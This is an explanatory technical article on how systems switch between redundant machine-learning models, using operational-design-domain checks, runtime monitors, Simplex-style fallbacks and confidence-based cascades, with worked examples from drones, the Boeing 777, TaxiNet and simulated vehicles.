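# Switching between redundant AI models by thresholds and recent performance: selection rules, assumptions and failures

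## What it means to switch between redundant models

In engineering, redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same job, so that the system keeps working when one fails. The components can be pumps, sensors, computers or models. A model here is a program, today often a neural network, that turns an input such as a camera image into an output such as a list of the people in it. A system with several models for one task can either combine their outputs or switch between the models. When it switches, a rule picks one model at each moment, and the system acts only on that model's output. Aircraft makers have switched between flight-control programs for decades, and computer scientists have studied how to choose between algorithms since the 1970s. Engineers now apply the same idea to machine-learning models, whose errors are harder to predict than those of conventional software.

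### The parts of a switching system

A drone that lands by itself has to check that nobody is standing underneath it. *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, by Torens, Schirmer and Durak, describes a German Aerospace Center design that gives such a drone two person detectors. One is trained on images taken below 20 metres and the other on images taken between 20 and 50 metres, because a person takes up far fewer pixels from 50 metres than from ten. A small program reads the flight conditions, mainly the altitude, and passes on the output of exactly one detector. A component's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which its designers intend it to work correctly. Torens and colleagues have not yet tested the mechanism in flight, but the example is simple enough to introduce the terms.

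Each detector is a *base model*, one of several models that can each produce the output the system needs. The *selector*, or switching logic, is the program that chooses between them. It bases its choice on a *selection signal*, which here is the altitude. In other systems the signal is a score that a model attaches to its own output, or a record of past errors. Many systems also rank their models. The *primary model* is the one the system uses by default, usually the most capable, and the *fallback* is whatever takes over when the selector rejects the primary. The drone's two detectors are not ranked, because each covers its own range of heights. They would be ranked if the drone relied on the medium-altitude detector for the whole descent and switched to the other only when something looked wrong. A fallback can also be an action instead of a model, such as breaking off the landing when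 neither detector is fit for the conditions.

In notation, call the base models *f*₁, *f*₂, … *f*ₖ. At time *t* the system has an input *x*ₜ (the camera image), a current state *z*ₜ (altitude, speed, battery charge) and a history *H*ₜ (past outputs, past errors, which model was running). The selector is a function *S* that maps state and history to one index:

*i* = *S*(*z*ₜ, *H*ₜ), with *i* between 1 and *k*

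and the output of the whole system is *f*ᵢ(*x*ₜ).

A *threshold rule* compares the selection signal with a fixed limit. On the drone, *S* returns the medium-altitude detector above 20 metres and the low-altitude detector below. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) describe a more general version from an aviation standard in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. A monitor checks the outputs of a complex function and switches control to a recovery function once they pass a limit that engineers set in advance.

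A *performance rule* compares the models with one another instead. It records the error *e*ᵢ of each model over the last *n* steps and picks the model with the smallest average, (1/*n*) · Σ *e*ᵢ(*t* − *j*) for *j* = 1 to *n*. Unlike a threshold rule, it does not require knowing in advance where each model works well, but it does require measuring each model's error during operation. A weather service can do this every day by comparing its forecasts with the observed weather, but a landing drone does not find out whether the pad that looked empty in the last frame was empty.

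The two detectors are only loosely "redundant". Their domains meet at 20 metres, so only one of them is fit for use at almost every height, and switching widens the range of heights the drone can cover. In other systems, both models can handle nearly every input, and switching is meant to catch the cases where the usual model goes wrong. The selector needs a working altimeter and correct limits to divide up a range of heights. Catching errors is much harder, because the selector needs some sign that an output is wrong when the right answer isn't available for comparison.

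### Selection, voting and averaging

Voting and averaging are the usual alternatives to selection. In a vote every model gives an answer and the system takes the majority's. In averaging, which suits numerical outputs, the system takes a mean, possibly with more weight on some models than on others. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) puts selection and averaging into one formula. For two controllers with outputs *C*₁ and *C*₂, the system's output is

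*C* = *W*₁*C*₁ + *W*₂*C*₂

Switching between two controllers is an extreme case of weighted averaging. In normal operation, the first controller has a weight of 1 and the second has a weight of 0, and these weights swap when the first controller is about to endanger the system. The paper proposes adjusting the weights dynamically because a sudden swap can disrupt a device that is sensitive to small changes in control, such as a pacemaker.

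Selecting one model's output gives up the cancelling of errors that comes from combining several. Suppose three detectors each give a wrong yes-or-no answer on 5% of images, independently of one another. Their majority vote is wrong on about 0.7%. Likewise, the average of three independent measurements has a typical error about 1.7 times smaller than that of any one of them. A selector does not get this benefit, because its output at any moment is exactly as good as that of the model it picked. Torens and colleagues make this distinction when they compare their mechanism with sensor fusion, which merges several sensor readings into one estimate. Fusion can improve on its inputs, whereas their selector only ensures that the output it forwards comes from a component operating inside its stated conditions.

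The loss can be smaller than calculated, because the calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that correlated faults are common in learned components. Voting also assumes that every model is competent. At 40 metres, the low-altitude detector is outside its training conditions, so counting its answer would add noise.

Selection preserves two things that voting and averaging lose or weaken, a single traceable source for each output and the separation between models. After a bad output, an investigator can name the model that produced it and the reading that led the selector to choose that model. Keeping the models separate also helps with certification. Torens and colleagues point out that there is no straightforward way to fuse two trained models into one that works reliably at both heights, and that a newly trained replacement would have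 to be certified again. With a selector, each detector needs approval only for its own conditions, and a third detector for 40 to 60 metres could be added without changing the other two. Torens and colleagues also note that the selector is small, deterministic software, which engineers can check by conventional methods. Those methods can verify the code, but whether 20 metres is the right height to switch at depends on how the detectors behave.

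The other advantage of switching is that it can use less computing. A small drone typically lacks the processing capacity and battery power to run all the detectors at once. CSIRO's *Homogeneous Redundancy*, an entry in the Australian science agency's collection of design patterns for AI, also lists the time several AI components take to run and reach consensus as a drawback of that approach. A selector that reads the altitude can choose before any detector has run, but one that compares the detectors' outputs or their latest errors has to run them all first, so it uses about as much computing as a vote.

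### Two lines of origin

Switching has one origin in computer science and another in control engineering. Rice (1975) gave the computer-science version its standard form in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*: given a set of problems, a set of algorithms and a measure of performance, find the mapping from problems to algorithms that performs best. Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2019) observe in their survey, *Automated algorithm selection*, that for practically every intensively studied computational problem, different algorithms work best on different instances, and that for hard problems, mostly no single algorithm is best overall. Machine-learning researchers applied the idea to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. In *dynamic classifier selection*, the system finds the labelled examples most similar to a new input and uses the classifier that did best on them. In all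 this work, the aim is good performance over many cases, so an occasional wrong choice does little harm.

Control engineers wanted to use controllers that performed very well but that nobody could fully verify, without making the system's safety depend on them. In 2001 Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published an architecture for this called Simplex. As Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, Simplex switches between a high-performance subsystem and a high-assurance one, so that the whole has the features of the first and the safety of the second. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still uses the pattern to guard a learned controller during operation. Designers accept that the fallback usually performs worse under normal conditions, and they judge the selector by whether it ever leaves the high-performance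 controller in charge for too long.

The standard practical example is the Boeing 777, the company's first fly-by-wire airliner, in which computers turn the pilots' control movements into electrical commands to the control surfaces. According to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), the aircraft runs a complex controller alongside a secondary one that uses the older 747's control laws (the calculations that turn inputs into commands). This arrangement keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier, simpler design.

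More detailed accounts of the 777 describe something a little different. Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, a handbook chapter by a Boeing engineer, lists three operating modes:

| Mode | What produces the commands | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Three flight computers, with all functions, including protection against stalls, overspeed and steep banking | Default |
| Secondary | The same computers, with reduced functions and no such protection | Failures that leave the system unable to support Normal mode, for example the loss of all air data |
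| Direct | The actuator electronics, straight from the pilots' controls | Failure of all three computers, certain other faults, or a switch in the cockpit |

SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, an entry in an online aviation-safety reference, adds that in Secondary mode the computers use simplified calculations, the autopilot disconnects, and the elevator and rudder become more sensitive at some airspeeds. Bartley writes that the aircraft can fly like this for a long time, though an airline may not dispatch it that way.

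Neither account connects Secondary mode with the 747, so that detail rests on Jackson and colleagues. The more important difference is that Simplex switches based on the state of the controlled system, whereas in both detailed accounts the aircraft changes mode because equipment has failed or data are missing, regardless of how well the normal control laws are flying it. On that description, a design error in those laws would not trigger the switch if every computer and sensor was still working.

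The 777 also shows that a system can vote and switch at once. Within a mode, each of the three flight computers calculates the command for every actuator, compares its result with the other two, and sends out the middle value, so one wild result has no effect. The aircraft treats its three radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, in the same way. If one altimeter has already failed and the other two then disagree by more than a preset amount, the computers discard both readings, because the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. A system with only two models has this problem from the start. It can detect an error when the models disagree, but it needs further information to choose between them.

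### When switching pays

How good that further information has to be is a matter of arithmetic. The figures that follow are illustrative and come from no real system. Model A, the primary, errs on 2% of inputs. Model B, the fallback, errs on 5%. Both err together on 1%. Every input then belongs to one of four cases:

| Case | Share of inputs | Effect of switching from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 94% | None |
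| Only A wrong | 1% | Removes an error |
| Only B wrong | 4% | Adds an error |
| Both wrong | 1% | None |

Let *h* be the share of the "only A wrong" cases in which the selector switches to B, and *f* the share of the "only B wrong" cases in which it does so. The error rate of the whole system is

0.02 − 0.01*h* + 0.04*f*

The second term measures the errors that switching prevents, and the third measures the errors it causes. A *missed switch* occurs when the selector stays with A although only B is right. A *needless switch* occurs when it leaves A although A is right. A needless switch does not reduce accuracy in the 94% of cases where both models are right, but it creates an error in the 4% where only A is right.

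Switching lowers the error rate only if *h* is more than four times *f*, because there are four times as many cases where a switch would do harm as cases where it would help. With *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, the rate falls from 2% to 1.4%. With *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.2, it stays at 2%, even though the selector switches in 80% of the cases where it should and doesn't switch in 80% of the cases where it shouldn't. A selector that switches at random, so that *h* and *f* are equal, makes the system worse than A alone.

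The factor of four is the 4% divided by the 1%, and it grows as the primary model improves. If better training cut the errors that only A makes from 1% of inputs to 0.1% and left B unchanged, *h* would have to be more than 40 times *f*. For switching to help, a selector that still caught 80% of those errors would then have to switch in fewer than 2% of the cases where only B is wrong. The same selector can therefore reduce errors with one version of the primary model and increase them with a better version.

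An *oracle selector* is an imaginary selector that picks a correct model whenever at least one of them is correct, so *h* = 1 and *f* = 0. Its error rate here is 1%, the lowest any selector can reach, because neither model is correct on the remaining 1% of inputs. Nobody can build an oracle, because it would need the right answer in advance, but anyone with labelled test cases can work out afterwards what it would have scored. The difference between the error rates of the best single model and the oracle, here one percentage point, is the most that any selector could gain with these two models. The selector that reached 1.4% achieved 60% of that gain.

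This analysis treats every error as equally bad, which suits the computer-science work better than the control-engineering work. On the landing drone, missing a person is far worse than detecting one who is not there and aborting the landing. If the errors that only A makes are twice as bad as those that only B makes, *h* has to exceed 2*f* instead of 4*f*. If they are more than four times as bad, even random switching is better than staying with A, and the designer should make B the default.

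## Rules that test the operating conditions

A selector can choose between models without using their outputs. It holds a list of conditions for each base model and uses only a model whose conditions all hold in the current situation. In aviation this list is the model's operational design domain (ODD). In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes the ODD from the *operational domain*, which covers the conditions under which the whole system has to work. A component's ODD is more detailed because engineers also use it to decide which training data to collect and what to monitor in operation.

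When several models have different ODDs, the selector must determine which of them are currently valid. It must also have the right one running before the situation changes, which is difficult on a drone that cannot run them all at once. The method of Torens and colleagues addresses both problems.

### How the method chooses

The method describes the aircraft's situation as a state *s*, a combination of quantities such as height and speed. An operational constraint is a test that is either true or false in a given state, and an ODD is a set of such constraints. A state satisfies an ODD *O*, written *s* ⊨ *O*, if every constraint in *O* is true. For example, if a laser altimeter's ODD requires a height below 15 metres and a speed below 10 m/s, a drone at 14 metres and 8 m/s satisfies it. A drone at 15 metres and 9 m/s does not, because the height constraint is false.

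To prepare for the next moment, the selector needs a description of which states can follow the current one. Torens and colleagues use a *guarded transition system*, which consists of states, possible starting states, possible inputs, guards and permitted transitions. A guard is a condition that an input must meet before the system can move from one state to another. In their example, the aircraft moves from "slow and low" to "medium speed and low" when the measured speed is between 10 and 20 m/s.

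The basic selection function, sel, finds every ODD that at least one possible next state satisfies:

sel(*s*) = { *O* : *s′* ⊨ *O* for some possible next state *s′* }

The system switches on all the corresponding models. At the next step, it forwards the output of a model whose ODD covers the new state. If several models qualify, it follows a fixed priority order or picks any of them.

A selection is *safe* if, at every step, at least one running model has an ODD that the new state satisfies. In symbols, for every step *i* there must be an *O* in sel(*s*ᵢ) such that *s*ᵢ₊₁ ⊨ *O*. (The printed definition has *s*ᵢ in both places, but the surrounding text makes clear that the models chosen now must fit the next state.) This is a narrow sense of "safe", because a model can still be wrong inside its ODD.

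Since sel can switch on more models than necessary, Torens and colleagues add an optimised function, selₒ, which looks for the smallest set of models that covers all the possible next states. It goes through those states one at a time, lists the combinations of models that cover the states so far, and keeps only the smallest.

This shortcut does not always find the smallest set. Suppose there are four possible next states. Model A fits states 1 and 2, model B fits 1 and 3, and model C fits 2 and 4. B and C together cover all four states. But after the first two states, the algorithm keeps only A, because A covers both on its own. It then adds B for state 3 and C for state 4, so it runs all three models. The selection is still safe, but running A wastes power.

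A next state that no ODD covers causes a worse problem. If the algorithm is followed literally, it has no combinations left at that point, so it starts again with the following state and no longer accounts for the states it had already covered. If the uncovered state comes last, the algorithm has nothing to return. Anyone implementing it would have to treat such states separately.

### Three altimeters

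Torens and colleagues illustrate the overlaps with three altimeters: a laser altimeter for 0 to 30 metres, a GPS-based one for 15 to 1,000 metres and a barometric one, which measures air pressure, for 800 to 1,000 metres. Looking at height alone, the selector has these options:

| Height | Valid altimeters |
|---|---|
| 10 m | Laser |
| 20 m | Laser, GPS |
| 500 m | GPS |
| 900 m | GPS, barometric |
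| 1,100 m | None |

At 20 metres the selector can use either the laser or GPS, and Torens and colleagues give the laser priority because it is more accurate. In their worked table the drone's height changes by at most five metres per step. At 25 metres the next height can be 20, 25 or 30 metres, all within range of both altimeters, so selₒ runs only the laser. At 30 metres the next height can be 35, where the laser is out of range. The basic function then runs both altimeters, whereas selₒ runs only GPS. A drone hovering at 30 metres under selₒ would therefore save battery power but lose the laser's more accurate reading, although the laser still works at that height.

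At 1,100 metres the method has no valid altimeter to choose. Designers can keep the aircraft out of such states or add a component that covers them. Otherwise the aircraft needs a contingency procedure.

Gaps are harder to see when the ODDs contain more than height. In Torens and colleagues' landing example, the laser also needs more than 40% battery charge and a speed of at most 15 m/s. GPS needs more than 20% charge and a speed of at most 10 m/s. A drone at 100 metres and 12 m/s then has no valid altimeter, because it is too high for the laser and too fast for GPS. A drone that comes in to land with 35% charge has no valid altimeter for the last 15 metres, because the laser needs more charge and GPS is not valid that low. The numbers are illustrative, but a real design can have the same kind of gap even if each sensor's conditions look reasonable by themselves. Finding it requires checking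 all the conditions together.

### Changing detectors during a landing

The two person detectors introduced earlier, whose ranges meet at 20 metres, also have speed limits of 5 m/s for the low-altitude detector and 15 m/s for the medium-altitude one. A drone that descends through 20 metres at 8 m/s has a valid detector above that height but none below it. Choosing a different model cannot solve this, so the flight controller has to slow the drone before it crosses 20 metres.

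The single shared height also affects how much computing power the drone needs. If the height again changes by up to five metres per step, a drone at 20 metres can be at 15 or 25 metres next. Neither detector covers both heights, so the drone has to run both detectors at once. Torens and colleagues point out that the hardware must be able to run as many models at once as selₒ ever returns. Here that number is two, even though selection was meant to avoid running several detectors.

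Extending the low-altitude detector's range to 25 metres would reduce the number of detectors that must run at once to one. At 20 metres, the low-altitude detector would cover every possible next height, and at 25 metres the medium-altitude detector would. The designers would have to train and certify the low-altitude detector for five more metres. The proposed high-altitude detector, for 40 to 60 metres, already overlaps the medium-altitude one by ten metres, so switching between them never requires running both.

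### Wrong readings, missing transitions and slow starts

These rules depend on correct measurements. Suppose the altimeter can be wrong by three metres in either direction. To guarantee that the detector it chooses is in range, the selector may use the low-altitude detector only at readings of 17 metres or less, and the medium-altitude one only at 23 metres or more. Between those readings, neither detector is guaranteed to be in range, so the ODDs would have to overlap by at least six metres to close the gap.

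Choosing between altimeters is harder because the selector needs the height to decide which altimeter to trust. If GPS shows 40 metres when the drone is really at 12, the GPS reading appears to be valid and the laser appears to be out of range. The selector then forwards the GPS reading and switches off the laser, which could have revealed the error. For this kind of reason, *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) specifies trusted inputs for run-time monitors, and it warns that faults in values, timing or synchronisation can defeat a monitor. Even a correct reading can arrive too late. If the drone is descending at 5 m/s, a reading that is half a second old is 2.5 metres too high.

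The transition system must also include every state that can actually come next. Suppose a downdraught takes the drone from 30 metres to 10 in one step, when the transition system allows a change of only five metres. The optimised function has left only GPS running, and GPS is not valid at 10 metres. The basic function would have kept the laser on and still had a valid reading. selₒ therefore saves power by relying more heavily on the transition system. Allowing larger jumps is safer, but the selector then has to keep more models running because more states can come next.

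*Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* instead proposes learning a monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD. The monitor's predictions can also be wrong.

Torens and colleagues assume that a model can start instantly, and they plan to relax this assumption in later work. If the low-altitude detector takes two seconds to start, a drone descending at 5 m/s descends ten metres before the first output arrives. The selector would have to start the detector at 30 metres to have it ready at 20. In the formula for sel, "possible next state" would become "any state possible by the time the model is ready". This adds states to cover, so the models' ODDs need to overlap more or the drone has to run more models at the same time.

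### When a model fails inside its ODD

Even with perfect measurements and instant starts, the selector depends on the ODD correctly describing the conditions in which the model works. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested this on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from a camera image, and a conventional controller turns the estimate into a steering angle.

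The researchers simulated more than 4,000 runs within TaxiNet's nominal operating regime, varying the clouds, rain, starting position and time of day (6 am to 6 pm). The aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there. It succeeded in only 55.2% of runs and left the runway in 9.1%. A selector that checked only whether the aircraft was inside this regime would have kept the network in control in every run.

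Some causes were easy to identify. TaxiNet did badly in the dim early morning and about 1,450 metres down the runway, where another runway crosses it and the markings disappear. Its poor results on clear afternoons were more surprising, because the runway was bright and easy to see. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the camera image during the afternoon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the irregular performance disappeared. When they reran the failed cases with the true position in place of the network's estimates, the controller met the requirement every time.

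The shadow problem arises only on clear afternoons, so a list with one permitted range for each condition could exclude it only by ruling out all afternoons or all clear skies. The definition that Torens and colleagues use does allow a constraint on the combination, such as "not both clear and afternoon", but somebody has to discover the combination first. Another option is to retrain the model, as Fremont and colleagues did with new images generated from the whole regime. Their better retrained version met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, but it still failed at the crossing. Recognising the remaining failures during operation would take evidence from the image or the model itself, such as a score computed from the input.

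An ODD can also contain mistakes. In the three-altimeter example, the GPS constraints include "number of satellites at least 0", which is true even when no satellites are in view, though a GPS receiver normally needs four to work out its height. The barometric altimeter's ODD requires the pressure to change by at least 2 hectopascals per second. At around 900 metres that means climbing or descending at roughly 18 m/s, so the altimeter would be invalid in level flight. The number was probably meant to be an upper limit. These entries only illustrate the notation, but a selector would apply them as written.

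Engineers do not yet have an established way to show that an ODD is complete. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for a learned component. Another obstacle is the number of combinations, since ten conditions with five ranges each produce almost ten million. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), an existing method for automated driving reduces the number of test scenarios by grouping similar ones, but does not account for complex interactions between conditions. TaxiNet's shadow problem was an interaction of this kind. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) finds no comprehensive process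 in the literature for showing that test data both cover the whole ODD and represent it fairly.

### Evidence from simulated vehicles

Alpizar Santana's doctoral thesis, *Risk-Aware Neural Network Ensembles* (University of York, 2022), used a simulated vehicle to measure whether switching improves safety, which Torens and colleagues have not done. The vehicle switches between groups of object detectors as it moves from one region of its ODD to another. Each group combines the outputs of four neural networks.

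The same mistake is more dangerous in some places than in others, which is the reason for switching. Alpizar Santana assumed that mistaking a bus for a car matters a great deal on a motorway, where it could lead to a bad overtaking decision, and much less in town. He built a motorway group to reduce two dangerous confusions, a town group to reduce three others, and a base group to reduce all five.

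A simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, then drove around a circular track past cubes with photographs on their sides. Each of its ten journeys had six laps, and each lap contained either motorway or town objects. The robot was supposed to slow down for buses, dogs and bicycles and to speed up for cars and motorbikes. If it got too close to a cube without detecting anything, the simulator recorded a crash. Alpizar Santana reports these averages per journey:

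| Detectors in use | Crashes | Correct "fast" actions | Correct "slow" actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching by region | 12.6 | 9.2 | 14.3 |
| Motorway group only | 14.9 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Town group only | 15.7 | 8.9 | 12.7 |
| Base group only | 15.3 | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| Best single model | 16.3 | 10.1 | 10.9 |

Switching led to about 18% fewer crashes than the base group, which is the natural comparison because it was meant for both regions. But ten journeys are a small sample, and Alpizar Santana gives no significance test. The motorway group also had fewer crashes than the base group, even though it drove through town too, which suggests that chance or a difference in general quality affected the results. The reason crashes fell is also unclear, because he specialised the groups to avoid confusing one object with another, whereas a crash meant that the robot had missed an object altogether.

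The thesis assumes that designers can identify the regions in advance. It describes a component that would recognise them from GPS, weather sensors and a camera, but does not report how often that component chooses the wrong region. The experiment is therefore better evidence that specialised detectors are useful than that a complete selector would work.

In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a selector to learn which model suits which conditions. They simulated cars with different controllers in different combinations of weather, time of day, road type and distance to other road users, and recorded whether each run broke a safety rule. The selector learned from these results to estimate each controller's probability of breaking the rule. It chose the controller with the lowest probability, or switched to a slow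 fail-safe controller if even that probability was too high.

In a small test with four specialised controllers, the selector's probability of picking the expected one ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. It sometimes confused heavy rain at noon with heavy rain at sunset. This did little harm, because the two controllers for those conditions performed almost equally well. Such confusion would be dangerous if only one of the controllers could handle both situations.

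In the larger tests, which used 15 controllers, the benefit of selection depended on the conditions the controllers had trained for. When the controllers specialised in different conditions and together covered all those tested, averaging their outputs broke the safety rule in more than half of the lane-keeping runs and in almost 90% of runs in a harder setting with pedestrians and other traffic. Selection did clearly better in both. When the tests included conditions that none of the controllers had trained for, every method broke the rule in more than half of the runs unless it could use the fail-safe controller. When all the controllers had trained on the full range of conditions, selection without the fail-safe was slightly worse than averaging in the lane-keeping test, because the selector had few differences between controllers to exploit.

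## Rules that test a confidence or anomaly score

To catch failures like TaxiNet's, which happened inside its approved conditions, a selector usually uses a score computed from the individual input or output. A *confidence score* should be high when the model's answer is right. An *anomaly score* should be high when the input is unlike the training data. Comparing a score with a fixed limit is still a threshold rule, but a score is harder to trust than an altimeter's measurement of height because it only estimates whether an answer is right.

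### How a cascade works

Most of these rules form a *cascade*, a sequence of models in which each one answers only if the models before it were not confident enough. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, Google Research, 2023) describes the standard algorithm. The system runs the first model and outputs its answer if its score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the system runs the second model and compares that model's score with a second threshold, and so on. The last model answers whatever its score. A safety-critical system can replace this last step with a refusal, which hands the decision to a person or triggers a cautious action such as braking.

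Many cascades are designed to save computing, so they first run the model that uses the least. The primary is then the least capable model, and the selector passes difficult inputs to a better one. Suppose the first model uses 1 unit of computing per input and the second uses 10. If the first passes on 30% of inputs, the cascade uses an average of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units per input, compared with 10 for the second model alone. If it passes on more than 90%, the cascade uses more computing than the second model alone, because both models run on every input passed on.

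### What the usual scores miss

The most common score is the *top-class probability*. A classifier computes one raw number *f* for each class, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*f*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*f*ⱼ)

Softmax converts raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0 for three traffic signs into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the score is the largest of these, 0.936. The model already computes these probabilities, so the score adds almost no computation. But they cover only the classes the network has learned. If the camera picks up an advertising poster, the network still divides the whole probability among traffic signs, and it may give almost all of it to one of them.

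Another score is the disagreement among several separately trained networks. Their answers tend to diverge where the training data doesn't determine the answer. This score takes as much computing as a vote, and it misses every error that the networks share, such as errors learned from the same mislabelled images.

An input's distance from the training data can serve as an anomaly score. The system turns each input into a list of numbers, often taken from an inner layer of the network, and measures how far this list is from those of the training examples. This can expose the poster, but the model doesn't necessarily get unusual inputs wrong. It may correctly read a sign in strange light, far from anything in its training data, and misread a familiar-looking sign that resembles another. If the numbers leave out the detail that separates two signs, the distance won't reflect that detail.

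Language models write text instead of choosing from a list of classes, so rules for switching between them use other scores. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026) lists three triggers for moving on to a stronger language model: a verifier that checks the answer, a separate model that scores its quality, and the probabilities that the first model assigned to the pieces of text it produced. A verifier can work well for computer code, which it can run, but few questions have answers that a program can check. The text probabilities partly measure the choice of words, so a correct answer that the model could have phrased in many ways can look uncertain. Anyone who can influence one of these scores can influence which model answers.

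### Setting the threshold from costs

The right threshold depends on what errors and switches cost. Let *C* be the cost of a wrong answer and *k* the cost of switching, which can include computing, delay and inconvenience. The second model errs at rate *e*, and the primary's answer is right with probability *p*. Keeping the primary's answer has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, while switching has an expected cost of *k* + *eC*. Switching is cheaper when

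*k* + *eC* < (1 − *p*)*C*

Dividing by *C* and rearranging gives the rule: switch when

*p* < 1 − *e* − *k*/*C*

With *C* = 100, *k* = 2 and *e* = 0.05, the threshold is 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93.

| Probability that the primary is right | Expected cost of keeping | Expected cost of switching | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 15 | 7 | Switch |
| 0.93 | 7 | 7 | Equal |
| 0.98 | 2 | 7 | Keep |

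If an error costs only 10, the threshold falls to 0.75 because switching costs more relative to the errors it prevents. If an error costs 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.948. It never exceeds 0.95, however costly errors are, because above that confidence the primary is more likely to be right than the second model.

The formula is a special case of a result that Jitkrittum and colleagues prove. Total cost is lowest if the system switches exactly when the second model's probability of being right exceeds the first model's by more than *c*, the cost of switching. In the formula, *c* is *k*/*C* and the second model's probability of being right is 1 − *e*.

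Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper, sets a threshold for refusing to answer. If a wrong answer has loss *C*, and a refusal has loss *r* and can't itself be wrong, the system should refuse when *p*, the probability that its answer is correct, is below 1 − *r*/*C*. With *r* = 20 and *C* = 100, it refuses when *p* is below 0.8.

### When the score is not a true probability

The formula needs the real probability that the primary is right, but the selector has only the score. A score is *calibrated* if it matches the observed success rate, so that, for example, 90% of answers with a score of 0.9 are right. Engineers check this on labelled data by grouping answers with similar scores and counting how many in each group are correct.

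Suppose the primary overstates its confidence by five points, so an answer with a real probability of 0.88 gets a score of 0.93. The selector still switches when the score is below 0.93, which now corresponds to a real probability below 0.88. It therefore wrongly keeps answers with real probabilities between 0.88 and 0.93. At 0.88, the expected loss is 12 units from keeping the answer and 7 from switching. At 0.93, the two losses are equal. If the answers are spread evenly across this range, keeping them adds an average of 2.5 units of loss per answer. If the model instead understates its confidence by five points, the selector switches needlessly when the real probability is between 0.93 and 0.98, with the same average added loss.

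Designers can correct a constant error by moving the threshold, in this case from 0.93 to 0.98. They can do this without the formula by trying every threshold on labelled data and keeping the one with the lowest total loss. This works for any distortion that preserves the order of the scores.

A single threshold fails when the same score corresponds to different accuracy in different conditions. For example, a model might give a score of 0.95 to 1,000 images, 900 taken in daylight and 100 at night. It is right on 882 of the daylight images (98%) and 68 of the night images (68%), or 950 in total, so the score is perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 0.93, the selector keeps all 1,000 answers, although each night image has an expected loss of 32 units and switching would reduce it to 7. Raising the threshold above 0.95 would send the daylight images to the second model too, which would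 raise their expected loss from 2 units each to 7. The selector needs a second signal, such as the light level, to tell the groups apart.

### When the second model's errors vary

The formula uses one error rate *e* for all inputs, so even with a perfect estimate of *p*, a selector that uses only the primary's confidence can choose wrongly. It makes the same choice for every image on which the primary has, say, an 80% chance of being right, but the better choice also depends on the second model. If the second model errs on 5% of such images, the expected loss is 7 units for switching and 20 for keeping the first answer, so the system should switch. If the second model errs on 40% of them, the expected loss for switching is 42, so the system should keep the first answer.

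Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a confidence threshold is as good as the optimal rule if ranking the inputs by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. A constant *e* guarantees this but isn't necessary. For example, if the second model makes half as many errors as the first on every kind of input, switching helps most where the first model is weakest, so the two rankings agree. Only the threshold changes, because the gain from switching is now (1 − *p*)/2, which exceeds *k*/*C* = 0.02 whenever *p* is below 0.96.

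A threshold on the first model's confidence can choose badly when the second model is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues showed this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their first model was trained on every class, and their second, a larger network, was trained on all the dog pictures but only a fraction of the others. The threshold sends the second model every image on which the first has low confidence, including many without a dog, on which the second model does worse than the first. A rule that used both models' confidence brought clear gains over one that used only the first's when the second model had trained on 4% or 2% of the non-dog pictures, but did little better when it had trained on all of them.

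Noisy labels cause a different problem. The researchers gave random labels to all the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures. Neither model could learn those classes, so the first had low confidence on them, and the second did no better. Switching then used extra computation without making the answer more likely to be right. The same would happen if a road sign were too dirty for either model to read.

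Distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the inputs in use, can also distort the ranking. In another CIFAR-100 experiment, some classes had 500 training images each and the rest had 50, but the test set had equal numbers of each class. The larger second model performed better on the rare classes overall. The benefit of switching therefore depended on the class as well as on the first model's confidence, which came from training on unbalanced data.

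### Learning when to switch

As a remedy, Jitkrittum and colleagues propose training a small extra network to predict the benefit of switching. They run both models on labelled examples that were not used to train either model. In one version, an example gets the value +1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. These are the four cases in the earlier break-even table. The extra network learns to predict this value from the first model's full list of class probabilities, and the system switches when the prediction exceeds *c*. In operation, the second model runs only when the system switches to it.

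In the dog experiment, the extra network could learn to switch when low confidence was spread over several dog breeds, but not when it was between a cat and a fox. The top-class probability can be the same in both cases. The learned rules beat a plain confidence threshold in all three problem settings, most clearly for the specialist when the system could pass on only a small share of images. When both models were generalists, a plain threshold did about as well.

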